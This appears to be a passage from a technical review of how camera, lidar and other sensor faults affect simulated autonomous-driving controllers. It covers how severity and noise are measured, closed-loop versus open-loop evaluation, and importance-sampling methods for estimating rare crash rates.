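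The network crashed within 71 m in every case at both blanking levels, so we can't tell from these figures whether it would have tolerated 5% or 10%. If the test drew a new outcome at every 20-millisecond reading, the gaps averaged only two readings (40 milliseconds) at 50% blanking and ten readings (200 milliseconds) at 90%. In that case, the test didn't represent longer faults, such as a loose connector that cuts a sensor off for several seconds.

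The paper also doesn't define the null value, which matters for the accelerator program. That program adds 48.79 times the latest fall in engine speed to its command, with engine speed scaled so that the target is about 0.4. If a blanked reading becomes zero, the apparent fall adds nearly 20 to a command whose maximum is 1, and the program applies full throttle. When the true reading returns, the apparent rise cuts the throttle completely. At 90% blanking, the program would be at full throttle about 90% of the time. If the software repeated the last good reading instead, the throttle would hardly change.

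Blanking `trackPos` to zero would also switch the program to the higher of its two target speeds. The same blanking rate could therefore have a mild or severe effect, depending on the one line of code that sets what replaces a blanked reading.

The test covers only two of the 29 sensors. Blanking the range finders instead would be no fairer, because the accelerator program doesn't use them. The program's lower speed also gave it more time to recover. The experiment is good evidence that a simple controller can tolerate dropouts that cause a network trained on perfect readings to fail, but weak evidence about networks trained with missing readings, as in the Sensor Dropout method.

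### Noise in training and in testing

*Robust Deep RL for Autonomous Driving*, a Stanford poster by Chhor, Pandey and Patel, tested a similar type of network in TORCS with noisy sensor readings instead of missing ones. They scaled the inputs to about 1 and added independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores below are rewards, so higher is better.

| Training | Test without noise | Test with noise |
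|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 3,579 | 2,340 |
| With noise | 3,137 | 3,312 |

Noise cut the first network's score by 35%. The network trained with noise scored 42% higher than the first in the noisy test, but 12% lower in the clean test. Across a wider range of noise levels, the method failed at around 20% noise, and training took longer as the noise increased. Adding layers to the network didn't help.

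The reward combines speed with position and heading, so the drop from 3,579 to 2,340 could mean that the car drove more slowly throughout or that about a third of its runs ended almost immediately. Chhor and colleagues call for repeated runs to check whether noise caused the poor results. Another reason for caution is that the second network scored 175 points higher with noise than without it, which may be ordinary variation between runs.

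### Camera errors in metres

A camera fault is harder to grade than a wrong distance, because a percentage of damaged pixels doesn't show how far the controller misjudges the road. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, built a system that makes this error measurable. Its network turns a TORCS image into 13 numbers, including the car's heading and its distances to lane markings and other cars. A simple controller then steers by this rule:

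- steering = C × (heading − distance from lane centre / road width)

The gain C depends on the driving conditions. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 484,815 images and tested it on tracks it had not seen. Its average error was 0.033 radians (1.9 degrees) in heading, about 0.16 m in the distance to the current lane's markings, and 4.7 m in the distance to the car ahead.

The steering rule allows these errors to be compared by how far they move the car's resting position. On a road 13 m wide, a constant heading error of 0.033 radians (1.9 degrees) moves it by 0.033 × 13 = 0.43 m. A constant lane-position error of 0.16 m moves it by only 0.16 m, so the heading error has the larger effect. Chen and colleagues found that the car drove smoothly despite scattered wrong estimates. This fits the earlier steering example if the errors were brief, but their averages don't show how long each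 error lasted.

They also considered the system's 30 m range for reliable car detection sufficient at its top speed of 72 km/h. That is reasonable for moving traffic but not for a stationary car, since stopping from that speed takes about 29 m and the car travels another 2 m between decisions, which the system makes ten times a second.

Chen and colleagues' design lets a tester split a severity curve into two parts, though they didn't degrade the camera themselves. In the first part, the tester applies a blur or dirt pattern to the image and records the resulting error in metres and radians. In the second, the tester adds errors of that size and duration directly to the 13 numbers and records how the car drives. If the car copes, the controller can tolerate that much camera damage, and if it crashes, the tester can see which estimate was responsible.

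A follow-up study by Lee, Chen and colleagues (2019), *Deep Learning and Control Algorithms of Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, shows why both parts are necessary. They measured one network's errors on recorded images and again while the network drove. The average heading error rose from 0.034 to 0.043 radians when driving, and the error in the distance to a car in the middle lane rose from 7.0 to 9.2 m. They attribute the increases to timing, because the network processed about 15 images a second while TORCS produced more than 30. Timing can't fully explain the results, though, because the error in the car's position across the road fell from 0.54 to 0.40 m.

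The original DeepDriving system collected 413 damage points on one lap of the test track. The newer system collected none, although its estimates while driving were generally less accurate. Its controller also received exact information about nearby cars from the simulator, which was a major advantage. A camera fault would therefore look milder in the newer system, even if it degraded the network's estimates just as badly.

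### Newer racing controllers

Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained a controller that beat the fastest human times on three tracks in Gran Turismo 7. Its inputs are a camera image of 64 × 64 pixels and 17 other numbers, such as speed, acceleration and recent steering. They tested several trained versions on the Monza track with noise in one type of input at a time:

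| Input | Noise level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-visual readings | 2% | All versions completed laps |
| Non-visual readings | 4% | A third completed laps |
| Non-visual readings | Above 6% | None could drive |
| Camera image | 10% of pixels black | The versions consistently completed laps |
| Camera image | 20% of pixels black | None completed a lap |

Vasco and colleagues also plot the average lap time under non-visual noise, but only for completed laps, so the average at 4% noise leaves out two thirds of the versions.

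The image test picked new black pixels at random for every frame, so, unlike mud on a lens, it rarely hid the same detail for long. Blacking out the pixels that most influenced the controller, typically no more than 5% of the image, sharply reduced performance. Random noise can therefore make a camera controller look safer than it is, which is one reason to search for the worst cases separately. An ordinary change in lighting was also worse than 10% black pixels. The controller could not complete a lap at times of day other than the one used in training.

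A 2026 controller appears much more tolerant. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, added normally distributed noise to its observations on a simulated Berlin street circuit:

| Noise | Mean speed | Mean lap time | Sideslip violations (adjusted for lap time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.68 m/s | 53.75 s | 5.22 |
| Moderate | 42.63 m/s | 55.13 s | 4.40 |
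| Strong | 41.20 m/s | 57.16 s | 3.87 |

The car still finished its laps, but it was 6% slower under strong noise. Sideslip violations, in which the car slid beyond a stability limit, fell by about a quarter. Leng and colleagues explain that the controller drove more cautiously. A tester who measured only stability might conclude that worse sensors had improved the car's driving.

The paper doesn't give the size of "moderate" or "strong" noise, so readers can't tell how demanding the test was. The controller's type of input may also have helped it tolerate the noise. It receives a grid of cells one metre wide, marked 1 at a track boundary and 0 elsewhere. Small random errors leave that pattern easy to recognise, whereas a position error of 2 m would shift the entire boundary by two cells. The simulation also uses a linear tyre model, in which sideways grip keeps rising as the tyre slips more.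 A sudden steering correction that would make a real racing car slide may therefore do little harm in this test.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The same figure can describe very different faults:

| Test | Meaning of 10% |
|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | One reading in ten is missing |
| Chhor and colleagues | A standard deviation of 0.1 on a scaled input, or 20 m if the input is a range finder reading divided by 200 m |
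| TORCS's `-noisy` switch | A standard deviation of a tenth of the reading, or 0.6 m for an edge 6 m away |
| Vasco and colleagues, camera | One pixel in ten is black |

The distribution of the noise also matters. Fuchs and colleagues used uniform noise, in which every error between two limits is equally likely. If 10% refers to those limits, the standard deviation is only 5.8% and no error is larger than 10%. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10% exceeds the same limits about a third of the time.

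Comparing results from two tests can be misleading even when both use the same noise procedure. Vasco and colleagues followed the procedure of Fuchs and colleagues, whose controller avoided the edge of the track with up to 9% noise. That controller made 60 decisions a second, while Vasco and colleagues' controller made 10. If the noise is independent at each decision, averaging six times as many errors over the same period reduces the standard deviation of the average error by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. By this rough estimate, 9% noise at 60 decisions a second does about as much harm as 3.7% at 10. The decision rate alone could explain most of the apparent difference in noise tolerance, although the cars, tracks and inputs also differ.

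To compare two controllers, a tester needs to test both with the same faults, in the same car and on the same track, and state the errors' size in physical units and their duration. The tester also needs to account for speed. Limiting Verma and colleagues' network to the program's speed, for example, would show how much of the program's advantage came from driving more slowly.

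## Camera and lidar faults in road-driving simulators

A racing controller only has to get round the track quickly, so a sensor fault slows the car or makes it crash. On a road, a fault can also make the car run a red light, block a junction or swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. Testers can observe these failures in road-driving simulators such as CARLA, which include traffic, pedestrians and traffic rules. These simulators also generate camera images and lidar point clouds from a three-dimensional model of a town, so a tester can add simulated mud to the camera image, whereas a TORCS test would usually add an error to a distance measurement.

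The simulated car in Bench2Drive has six cameras, a lidar, five radars, satellite positioning and an inertial measurement unit, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The training data cover 44 kinds of traffic situation, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns. Each situation has five test routes, 220 in all, and each route is only about 150 m long, so a tester can see which situations a fault affects.

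### The driving score

The usual measure is the driving score, which comes from CARLA's public ranking of driving controllers, the Leaderboard. For N routes:

- driving score = (1/N) × sum over all routes i of (Rᵢ × Pᵢ)

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed (R) multiplied by an infraction penalty (P), which starts at 1. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed factor, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle or 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6.

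Multiplying the penalties can make a worse drive score higher. Suppose a car hits another vehicle at 2, 4, 6 and 8 km of a 10 km route and then finishes, scoring 100 × 0.60⁴ ≈ 13. If a camera fault makes the same car stop permanently just before the second collision, it scores 40 × 0.60 = 24, and the fault appears to have improved its driving. CARLA changed to a linear penalty in version 2.1 because entrants could gain by stopping early. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, note that the problem is worst on long routes, where infractions accumulate.

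Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Reporting the success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction, also helps. This measure does not reflect how serious a failure was, but a car cannot raise it by stopping early.

### The first camera-fault tests in CARLA

In 2018, Jha and colleagues used their fault injector, AVFI, to test an imitation-trained network that drove with a single front camera. They corrupted the image with an opaque patch, a transparent patch, water drops or one of two kinds of random noise. Success rates fell, traffic violations per kilometre rose, and both varied more between test scenarios. Delaying the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds, also increased violations significantly. AVFI also records the time between a fault and the first violation, which shows how much time a degradation monitor would have to react.

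These results were preliminary. Ceccarelli and Secci later ran a larger test with 17 camera faults, each present in every frame. The driver was a network that used one front camera and the car's speed. It drove 150 runs with each fault and another 150 with clean images, in a small town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. A run ended at the first collision or when time ran out.

With clean images, the car had four collisions in 150 runs. The next table compares some of the driving results with the earlier detection results on street photographs.

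| Fault | Single-camera object detectors | Driving in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| One dead pixel | Almost no effect | 5 collisions in 150 runs |
| Faint parallel lines (banding) | At most 4 points lost | 6 collisions in 150 runs |
| Scratched lens | 2 to 6 points lost on average | Among the five worst faults |
| Failed colour filter | Scores below 10 out of 100 | Not among the five worst |
| Strong blur | Scores below 60 out of 100 | Among the five worst faults |

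The other three of the five worst faults were a black image, random noise and condensation. This test showed no clear harm from one dead pixel or banding, since one or two extra collisions in 150 runs could easily be chance.

How bad an image looked only roughly indicated how dangerous the fault was. The scratched lens did little harm to the detectors on average but was one of the worst faults for driving. However, the driving test used only one scratch pattern, and the worst patterns had hurt the detectors too. The failed colour filter hurt the detectors more than the driving, perhaps because the driving network had trained on images with altered colours and the detectors had not. But the driving network had also trained with blur and noise, and both were still among the worst faults for driving.

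Ceccarelli and Secci describe the driver as robust to 200 dead pixels, about 0.3% of its small image, but later cite the collisions it had under this fault as evidence that barely visible faults can matter.

Most collisions happened in turns. On a straight road, the car usually still avoided a vehicle ahead. It also completed some straight runs with a black image, because it kept going and nothing was in the way. A test route without turns would therefore have missed much of the danger. Some faults also made the car stop permanently, so ranking the faults by collisions gave a different order from ranking them by success rate.

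### Fog, noise and written reasoning

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, produce a written reason along with each planned path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested how sensor faults affect both outputs of one such model, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1. Given camera images and the car's recent motion, it plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points and writes a short explanation, for example, that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

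The test was open-loop. Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied eight camera faults to 1,996 recorded clips and compared the planned paths with the recorded ones.

| Camera fault | Average path error | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | |
| Noise, level 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Light fog (about 500 m visibility) | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Darkness (brightness × 0.4) | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Overexposure (brightness × 1.6) | 2.06 m | 31.9% |
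| Noise, level 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% |
| Heavy fog (about 100 m visibility) | 2.09 m | 33.8% |
| Noise, level 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% |
| Noise, level 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% |

(The noise level is the standard deviation of the error in each pixel's brightness, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255.)

The average path error rose by at most 15%, but the explanations changed much more often. In one case, an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead became one to keep to the lane because nothing needed attention. The wording was as confident as with a clean image, so a passenger reading it would have had no hint of a camera fault.

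Some of the explanations may have changed by chance. The model's word choice is partly random, and even with the same random seed in each test, a tiny change in the image can alter which of two about equally likely words is picked. This could explain why the mildest noise changed 18% of explanations but barely affected path error.

A changed explanation usually came with a changed path. The paper gives an average deviation between the clean and corrupted plans of 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 m when it changed. It appears to calculate each deviation as the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points. The figures can't be average distances between the two paths, because each plan was only about 2 m from the recorded path on average. That puts the two plans at most about 4 m apart on average, whereas the paper's figures average 10 m overall. Dividing by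 8 (the square root of 64) gives a typical distance of about 0.5 m with the same explanation and 2.7 m with a changed one. The same conversion reduces the paper's 5 m danger threshold to about 0.6 m, far less than the multi-lane departure that Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe.

The effect of noise also depended on the driving situation. Following another vehicle had the lowest path error with clean images, at 1.75 m, but heavy noise raised it by 0.34 m, one of the largest increases. The error when stopping for signals rose slightly more, by up to 0.36 m. Averaging over all clips partly hides these increases, which occur in situations where a mistake can easily cause a crash.

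### Does open-loop error predict driving?

Open-loop tests can make even a complete loss of camera images look fairly mild. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested a planner called BridgeAD on recorded drives from a car with six cameras. With only the front view available, the average path error rose from 0.59 to 0.68 m. With blank images, it rose to 2.76 m, but just 1.83% of the planned paths led to a collision, compared with 0.09% normally. A car driving in traffic without camera images would probably crash soon, but errors can't accumulate in a recording.

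In the classic study of this problem, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and tested each with clean sensors at several stages of training, both on recorded data and in CARLA. Among the better half, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of successful drives had a magnitude of only 0.39 out of a possible 1.

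Two networks had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its drives and the other crashed in every one. The second network made a large but brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. A sideways view resembles what the car sees after it has turned away from its lane, so these images test whether the network can recover. Changing the error measure helped less. Counting only whether the network steered left, right or straight raised the correlation to 0.65. Adding up errors over several time steps should expose a lasting bias, but it did no better than the absolute error.

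Even the improved measures correlated less strongly with driving performance in a harder test. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 versions of a camera-and-lidar driver on CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 km and had more complex traffic. The left-right-straight measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score. Another of Codevilla and colleagues' measures, which counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

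Aich and colleagues got 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the network was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off and recorded how much its outputs varied. They also tuned the weights, so 0.69 may be too high if they used the same 82 versions to do it. Even if 0.69 is accurate, it leaves about half the variation in driving scores unexplained.

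NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, scores a planned path by simulating it for a few seconds. Wang and colleagues found an encouraging 0.90 for this score, but in the CARLA tests by Aich and colleagues, it predicted driving less well than the uncertainty-weighted error. Aich and colleagues suggest that this is because of the score's assumptions about how other road users react. Their study deserves more weight because it compared 82 versions, although all were variants of one design, while Wang and colleagues compared only eight methods.

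### The same faults offline and on a real car

These studies compared different networks with clean sensors, but sensor testers usually need to compare how different sensor faults affect the same network. The best evidence for this comes from a real-car study, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 camera and lidar faults to recorded data, then injected those that ran fast enough into a Volkswagen Passat's live sensor data. The car drove at 20 km/h along a street with bends and parked cars. One controller used a single network to steer from a camera image, and the other was a modular system that used lidar.

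| Fault | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | Average squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera image with only fine detail left (high-pass filter) | Average squared steering error of 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
| Random loss of lidar points | 74% of detections remained | Completed the route at the highest severity |
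| Scattered extreme errors in lidar points (impulse noise) | 96% of detections remained | Failed at all three severity levels |

Across all the camera tests, the rank correlation between steering error on recorded data and failure on the road was 0.56. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. Results on recorded data therefore helped predict failure, but not reliably enough to choose which faults to leave out of the road test.

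None of the five most damaging camera conditions in the recorded data was among the five worst on the road. The study had only 119 drives across all these faults and severity levels, which weakens this evidence. Most combinations had a single run, scored as pass or fail, so many faults tied for worst and the choice of five was partly arbitrary. More runs could also change the individual rows in the table.

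Testing on a real car also limits the choice of faults, because they must be computed as the car drives. One physically detailed snow model took about 36 seconds to process a lidar scan, far over the limit of 0.2 seconds, and Lambertenghi and colleagues had to replace such models with simpler ones. A simulator can pause while a detailed model runs, so it is better for testing realistic faults that are slow to compute.

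Together, these results support using open-loop tests to find faults that clearly change the controller's output, and to check hundreds of settings with little computation. A small open-loop error is not enough to show that a fault is safe, so every fault on the list is also worth testing in a short closed-loop run that includes a turn and a vehicle that brakes.

### Unfamiliar scenes with perfect sensors

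Even in a closed-loop test, a car with a dirty camera may hit an unusual obstacle that it would also have hit with a clean one, so researchers can mistake the cause of the crash. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how often this kind of failure happens without a sensor fault. They built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair had the same place and traffic, but one contained a standard CARLA situation and the other a changed version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

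| Driver | Input | Success rate, familiar scenes | Success rate, unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
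| Hand-written rules | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The seven learned drivers' success rates fell by 22.8% on average. The rule-based driver, which Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended to handle the new scenes, lost almost nothing, so nearly all the scenes were solvable. PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative loss even though it received the exact position of every object, so better sensors would not have helped it.

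The driving score missed some of this. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, while its success rate fell by 19.7%.

The drivers coped fairly well when they only had to brake for something unfamiliar, but did much worse when they had to steer around it or do something new, such as wait at a completely blocked road. In one blocked-road test, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed. In another, a wall stood across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest learned drivers went from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measured the wall's position. A working lidar therefore does not guarantee that a car will stop when its camera image is misleading.

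These results suggest running each sensor test four ways: a familiar scene with clean sensors, the same scene with the fault, an unfamiliar version with clean sensors, and the unfamiliar version with the fault. Suppose the success rates are 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%, in that order. The fault lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points in the familiar scene but by 30 in the unfamiliar one, so a test that used only familiar scenes would miss two thirds of the drop. If the car fails every unfamiliar run with clean sensors, that scene can't be used to measure the fault's effect.

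### Which perception errors cause crashes

Failing to detect a parked car does no harm if the car is well away from the planned path, like the one hidden in a side road in the earlier example. Errors close to the path can also be harmless. In *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often got a badly parked car's orientation wrong but could still pass it safely.

Losing the vehicle ahead for one second is a much smaller error by most detection scores. On a one-minute drive, the system would still detect that vehicle 98% of the time. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and the lead car brakes at 7 m/s² just as it disappears from the sensor data. The car behind continues at 20 m/s for that second, takes another 0.3 seconds to respond, and then brakes equally hard. It needs a gap of 20 × 1.3 = 26 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the lead car while travelling about 9 m/s faster.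 Without the lost second, it would have needed only 6 m.

If the lead car keeps a steady speed, the same one-second dropout does almost no harm. Even if the car behind speeds up at 2 m/s² because the road seems clear, it closes the gap by only 1 m before the lead car reappears. A test that starts the dropout at random moments will mostly produce this nearly harmless case.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that some of the collisions in their lidar tests happened because parked cars briefly vanished from the system's output. In completed drives, the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m. This fits the earlier finding by Piazzoni and colleagues that the length of gaps in detection matters more than the average detection rate.

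The danger also depends on which objects the controller has learned to rely on. At roadworks in *Fail2Drive*, PlanT 2.0 fell from a perfect score to zero when the traffic cones were missing, even though the large warning sign was still there. TransFuser++ had the opposite weakness, and its already low score fell to zero when the sign was missing. A lidar fault that hides a few small cones could therefore make one controller fail without affecting another.

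In a simulator, a tester can look for these critical moments by giving a copy of the controller corrupted sensor data at each step of a clean drive and comparing its planned path and braking with the original's. The steps with large differences are good places to start the fault in a closed-loop run. Faults that start elsewhere may still be dangerous, because a minor steering error can take several seconds to become a hazard.

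## Finding rare crashes and estimating how often they happen

A severity curve with 60 runs at each level shows where a controller starts to crash in one run out of three. It is nearly useless for a fault that causes one crash in 1,000 runs, because 60 runs have a 94% chance of including no such crash. Testers have to search for these rare crashes deliberately, and any estimate of how often they happen must then correct for having tested mostly in conditions where crashes are likely.

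### How many random runs are enough

If each run crashes with probability p, then n independent runs all finish safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%. For large n:

- upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The times below assume 6 seconds for each TORCS run, as before.

| To show that the crash rate is below | Runs needed, all without a crash | Time in TORCS |
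|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | 208 days |

If one run crashes, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 1.5 times as many runs to support the same claim.

Measuring a crash rate takes far more runs than showing that it is low. With n runs and a crash probability of p per run, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100 crashes. If 1 run in 1,000,000 crashes, that takes 100 million runs, or 19 years in TORCS.

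Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tried random testing on this scale in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They simulated a car with a noisy sensor at a junction where one other car could come from any of four directions. For one of those directions, they needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 crashes. All four directions together took three weeks on a computer cluster, even though the simulator was very simple and produced no camera images.

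### Learning where a controller is likely to crash

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind avoided most of these runs. They trained a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether a run would crash, and then simulated only the runs that looked dangerous.

The controllers learned to drive in TORCS by reinforcement learning. Each run used a newly generated track, described by 12 numbers for the position and curvature of its bends, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The finished controllers crashed once every 200 to 2,700 runs, which leaves very few crashes for training a predictor.

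Earlier versions of the same controller had crashed much more often, and the training logs contained those crashes, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on the last 150,000 or so runs from the controller's training. Its inputs were the 12 track numbers and a number for how far training had progressed, so it could learn both which tracks were difficult and how the controller was improving.

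To find a crash, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks, scored them with the predictor and simulated only the track with the highest score. They repeated this until the controller crashed. The predictor only has to rank the tracks correctly, so the search would choose the same track even if every crash probability were overestimated tenfold.

| | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
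| Runs until the first crash, median of five controllers | 1,000 | 5 |
| Range over the five controllers | 200 to 2,700 | 3 to 11 |
| Median time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes. Using the predictor mattered more than how many tracks were scored in each round. The median search took 23 runs with 100 tracks per round and 3 runs with 10,000.

A less demanding method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused crashes in training. It failed in TORCS. The controllers had trained on sharper bends than the test used, so fewer than 20 of the old crash tracks could occur in the test, and the finished controllers drove all of those safely. Past crashes are worth rerunning, but a rerun without crashes is weak evidence of safety.

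### From finding crashes to estimating their rate

A tester who simulates only the worst track in 1,000 will see a much higher crash rate than the controller has in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

- estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum over runs t of W(xₜ) × cₜ
- W(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here x is the starting condition, p(x) is how often it occurs in normal use, q(x) is how often the tester draws it, and c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If the tester draws a bad track 20 times as often as it normally occurs, each crash on it counts as one twentieth of a crash. The estimate is right on average as long as the tester can draw every starting condition that can lead to a crash. The choice of q then affects only how much the estimate varies.

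Let f(x) be the probability of a crash from starting condition x. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when:

- q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x)

This follows from writing q(x) as p(x) × g(x) / E[g], where E is the average over normal use. The variance of the estimate is then (E[g] × E[f/g] − E[f]²)/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[g] × E[f/g] is at least (E[√f])², with equality when g = √f.

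Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.00001 in 99% of runs and 0.01 in the other 1%, say those with a sharp bend. The overall crash probability is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.00011.

| How the tester draws runs | Share of runs from the risky 1% | Runs needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 910,000 |
| In proportion to p × √f | 24% | 141,000 |
| In proportion to p × f | 91% | 910,000 |

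The best sampling needs about 6.4 times fewer runs than random sampling. Sampling in proportion to the crash probability itself doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. It draws so few runs from the safe group that each crash there counts 11 times, and these rare, heavily weighted crashes make the estimate as noisy as it is with random sampling.

Testing only the risky group helps more with finding a crash than with estimating the crash rate. Random testing takes about 9,100 runs on average to find the first crash, while testing only the risky group takes 100. Uesato and colleagues found a similar gap in TORCS. Their predictor made the median search about 200 times shorter, but it reduced the runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three (with 95% confidence) only about 15-fold, from 11,000 to 750.

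Their procedure needs no formula for q:

1. Draw a starting condition as it would occur in normal use.
2. Keep it with probability √f, using the predictor's value for f. Otherwise discard it and draw again, which costs almost nothing because the simulator hasn't started.
3. Simulate the run. If it crashes, add 1/√f to a running total.
4. At the end, divide the total by the number of simulated runs and multiply by the average √f over a large number of fresh draws.

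The main danger is that the predictor gives a low score to something dangerous. Suppose that in the example this makes each risky run a hundred times less likely to be drawn than a safe one. Only about 14 of the 141,000 runs would then come from the risky group, with an 87% chance that none of them crashed. The estimate would usually be about 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining cases, a single crash from the risky group would carry enough weight to push the estimate to more than six times the true rate.

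A simple protection is to draw a tenth of the runs at random, ignoring the predictor's scores, and to include them in q. Each crash then has a weight of at most ten, and in the example the chance of seeing at least one crash from the risky group rises from 13% to about 79%. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both estimators and using the random one if it finds several crashes, which at most doubles the number of runs. For testers who need a formal guarantee, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs.

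### Adding sensor faults to the starting conditions

None of the crashes in the TORCS experiment came from a sensor fault. The sensors worked throughout, and only the shape of the track changed. The same method can search for dangerous faults if the tester adds the fault to the list of starting conditions:

```
x = [12 track numbers,
     bias = 0, freeze = 1, delay = 0, dropout = 0,
     severity = 0.4,
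     onset = 35 m before a bend]

p(x) = p(track) × p(type) × p(severity, given type)
       × p(onset, given track)
```

Each fault type has its own input of 0 or 1, because numbering the types from 1 to 4 would impose a false order on them, with a delay falling between a freeze and a dropout. Severity uses the fault model's scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Onset is easier to learn as a distance to the next bend than as a distance from the start line, because the same distance then means the same thing on every track. Duration can be another input.

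The predictor also needs examples of crashes under sensor faults, and a controller trained on clean sensors has none in its logs. The tester therefore has to save earlier versions of the controller during training and drive them with random faults. If those versions crash in 5% of runs, 20,000 runs will produce about 1,000 crashes and take 33 hours in TORCS. Severe faults also cause frequent crashes, but these help only if mild faults cause crashes in the same places, which the tester can check with a few hundred runs at an intermediate severity.

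Every run in this set-up has a fault, so the result is the chance of a crash given a fault. It still has to be combined with how often the fault occurs.

### Other ways to search

A tester who has no earlier versions of the controller needs another method. The alternatives differ in what they require and in whether they produce a rate:

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | A graded measure of danger, such as the smallest gap | Crashes and a crash rate |
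| Adaptive stress testing | A probability for every disturbance | The most likely crashes |
| Diffusion-based sampling | A graded measure of danger and a probability for every disturbance | A varied sample of likely crashes |
| Bayesian fault injection | Access to the variables inside the driving software | A list of critical moments and faults |
| Genetic search | A graded measure of danger | Fault settings that cause crashes |

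The **cross-entropy method** draws a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous 1% or so, shifts the sampling towards runs like them and repeats. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied it to two learned controllers on 2 km of simulated motorway with five other vehicles. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. The resulting traffic boxed the car in, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster than normal.

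The disturbances in that study came from other drivers, not from the sensors, and their assumed frequency came from recorded US motorway traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues measured danger by the time to collision from the centre of the car, which makes a sideswipe look worse than a front or rear collision, so the search found many sideswipes. Uesato and colleagues expect the method to work badly when crashes are rare and the only recorded outcome is whether the car crashed, because a batch with no crashes gives no information to guide the search.

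**Adaptive stress testing.** A reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances and learns to cause a crash. Researchers first applied the method in 2015, to a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes it in general form. At each step, the program's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a crash. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence that ends in a crash has the highest total reward. An extension looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit comparing an old controller with a new one.

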